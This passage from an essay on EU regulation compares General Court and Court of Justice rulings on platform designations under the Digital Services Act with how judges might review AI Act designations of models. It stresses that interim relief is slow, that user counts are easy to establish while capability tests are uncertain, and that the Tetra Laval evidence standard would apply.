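In February 2024 the General Court refused ByteDance's request to suspend its designation during the case, finding that the company hadn't shown that it would otherwise suffer serious and irreparable harm. In September 2023 a judge suspended Amazon's duty to publish a database of the advertisements on its site, but the Court of Justice reversed that order six months later.

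These refusals would matter more to AI developers because models don't last as long as platforms. ByteDance got its judgment eight months after asking for a fast-track procedure, which is quick for this court. Meta and Apple waited almost three years from designation to judgment. Few of the models that led the field in September 2023 were still worth designating by the summer of 2026. Even if a developer eventually won, it would have to comply for most of the model's useful life, and the judgment would mainly affect how the Commission treated later models.

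### Users can be counted

The facts in all of these cases were fairly easy to establish. TikTok had almost three times as many users as the threshold required, and Zalando had nearly twice as many, so a sizeable counting error would not have changed the result in either case. The companies and the Commission mostly argued about whom to count and what the total meant.

An assessor has to infer a model's capability from tests that can go wrong. Two teams that test the same model for hacking ability may get different results, whereas two teams that count the same users by the same rule should get the same number. The courts did not have to choose between conflicting scientific results in any of the platform judgments.

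EU judges have faced that problem in other areas, such as mergers, where the Commission has to predict how a market will change. They usually leave complex judgments to the Commission, but in *Tetra Laval*, a 2005 merger case, the Court of Justice said that judges must still check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable, consistent and complete, and whether it can support the conclusion. In an AI case, judges could use that test to ask why officials had ignored a second set of results, or how a model that failed most of its hacking tasks could count as dangerous. They would be less likely to decide for themselves how many tokens the model should have had for those tasks.

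The platform cases are therefore most useful for models above the compute threshold, where the AI Act also starts from a count. They are much less useful for a model like the one trained on 9 × 10^24 operations, because the Commission would have to defend its reading of the hacking tests.
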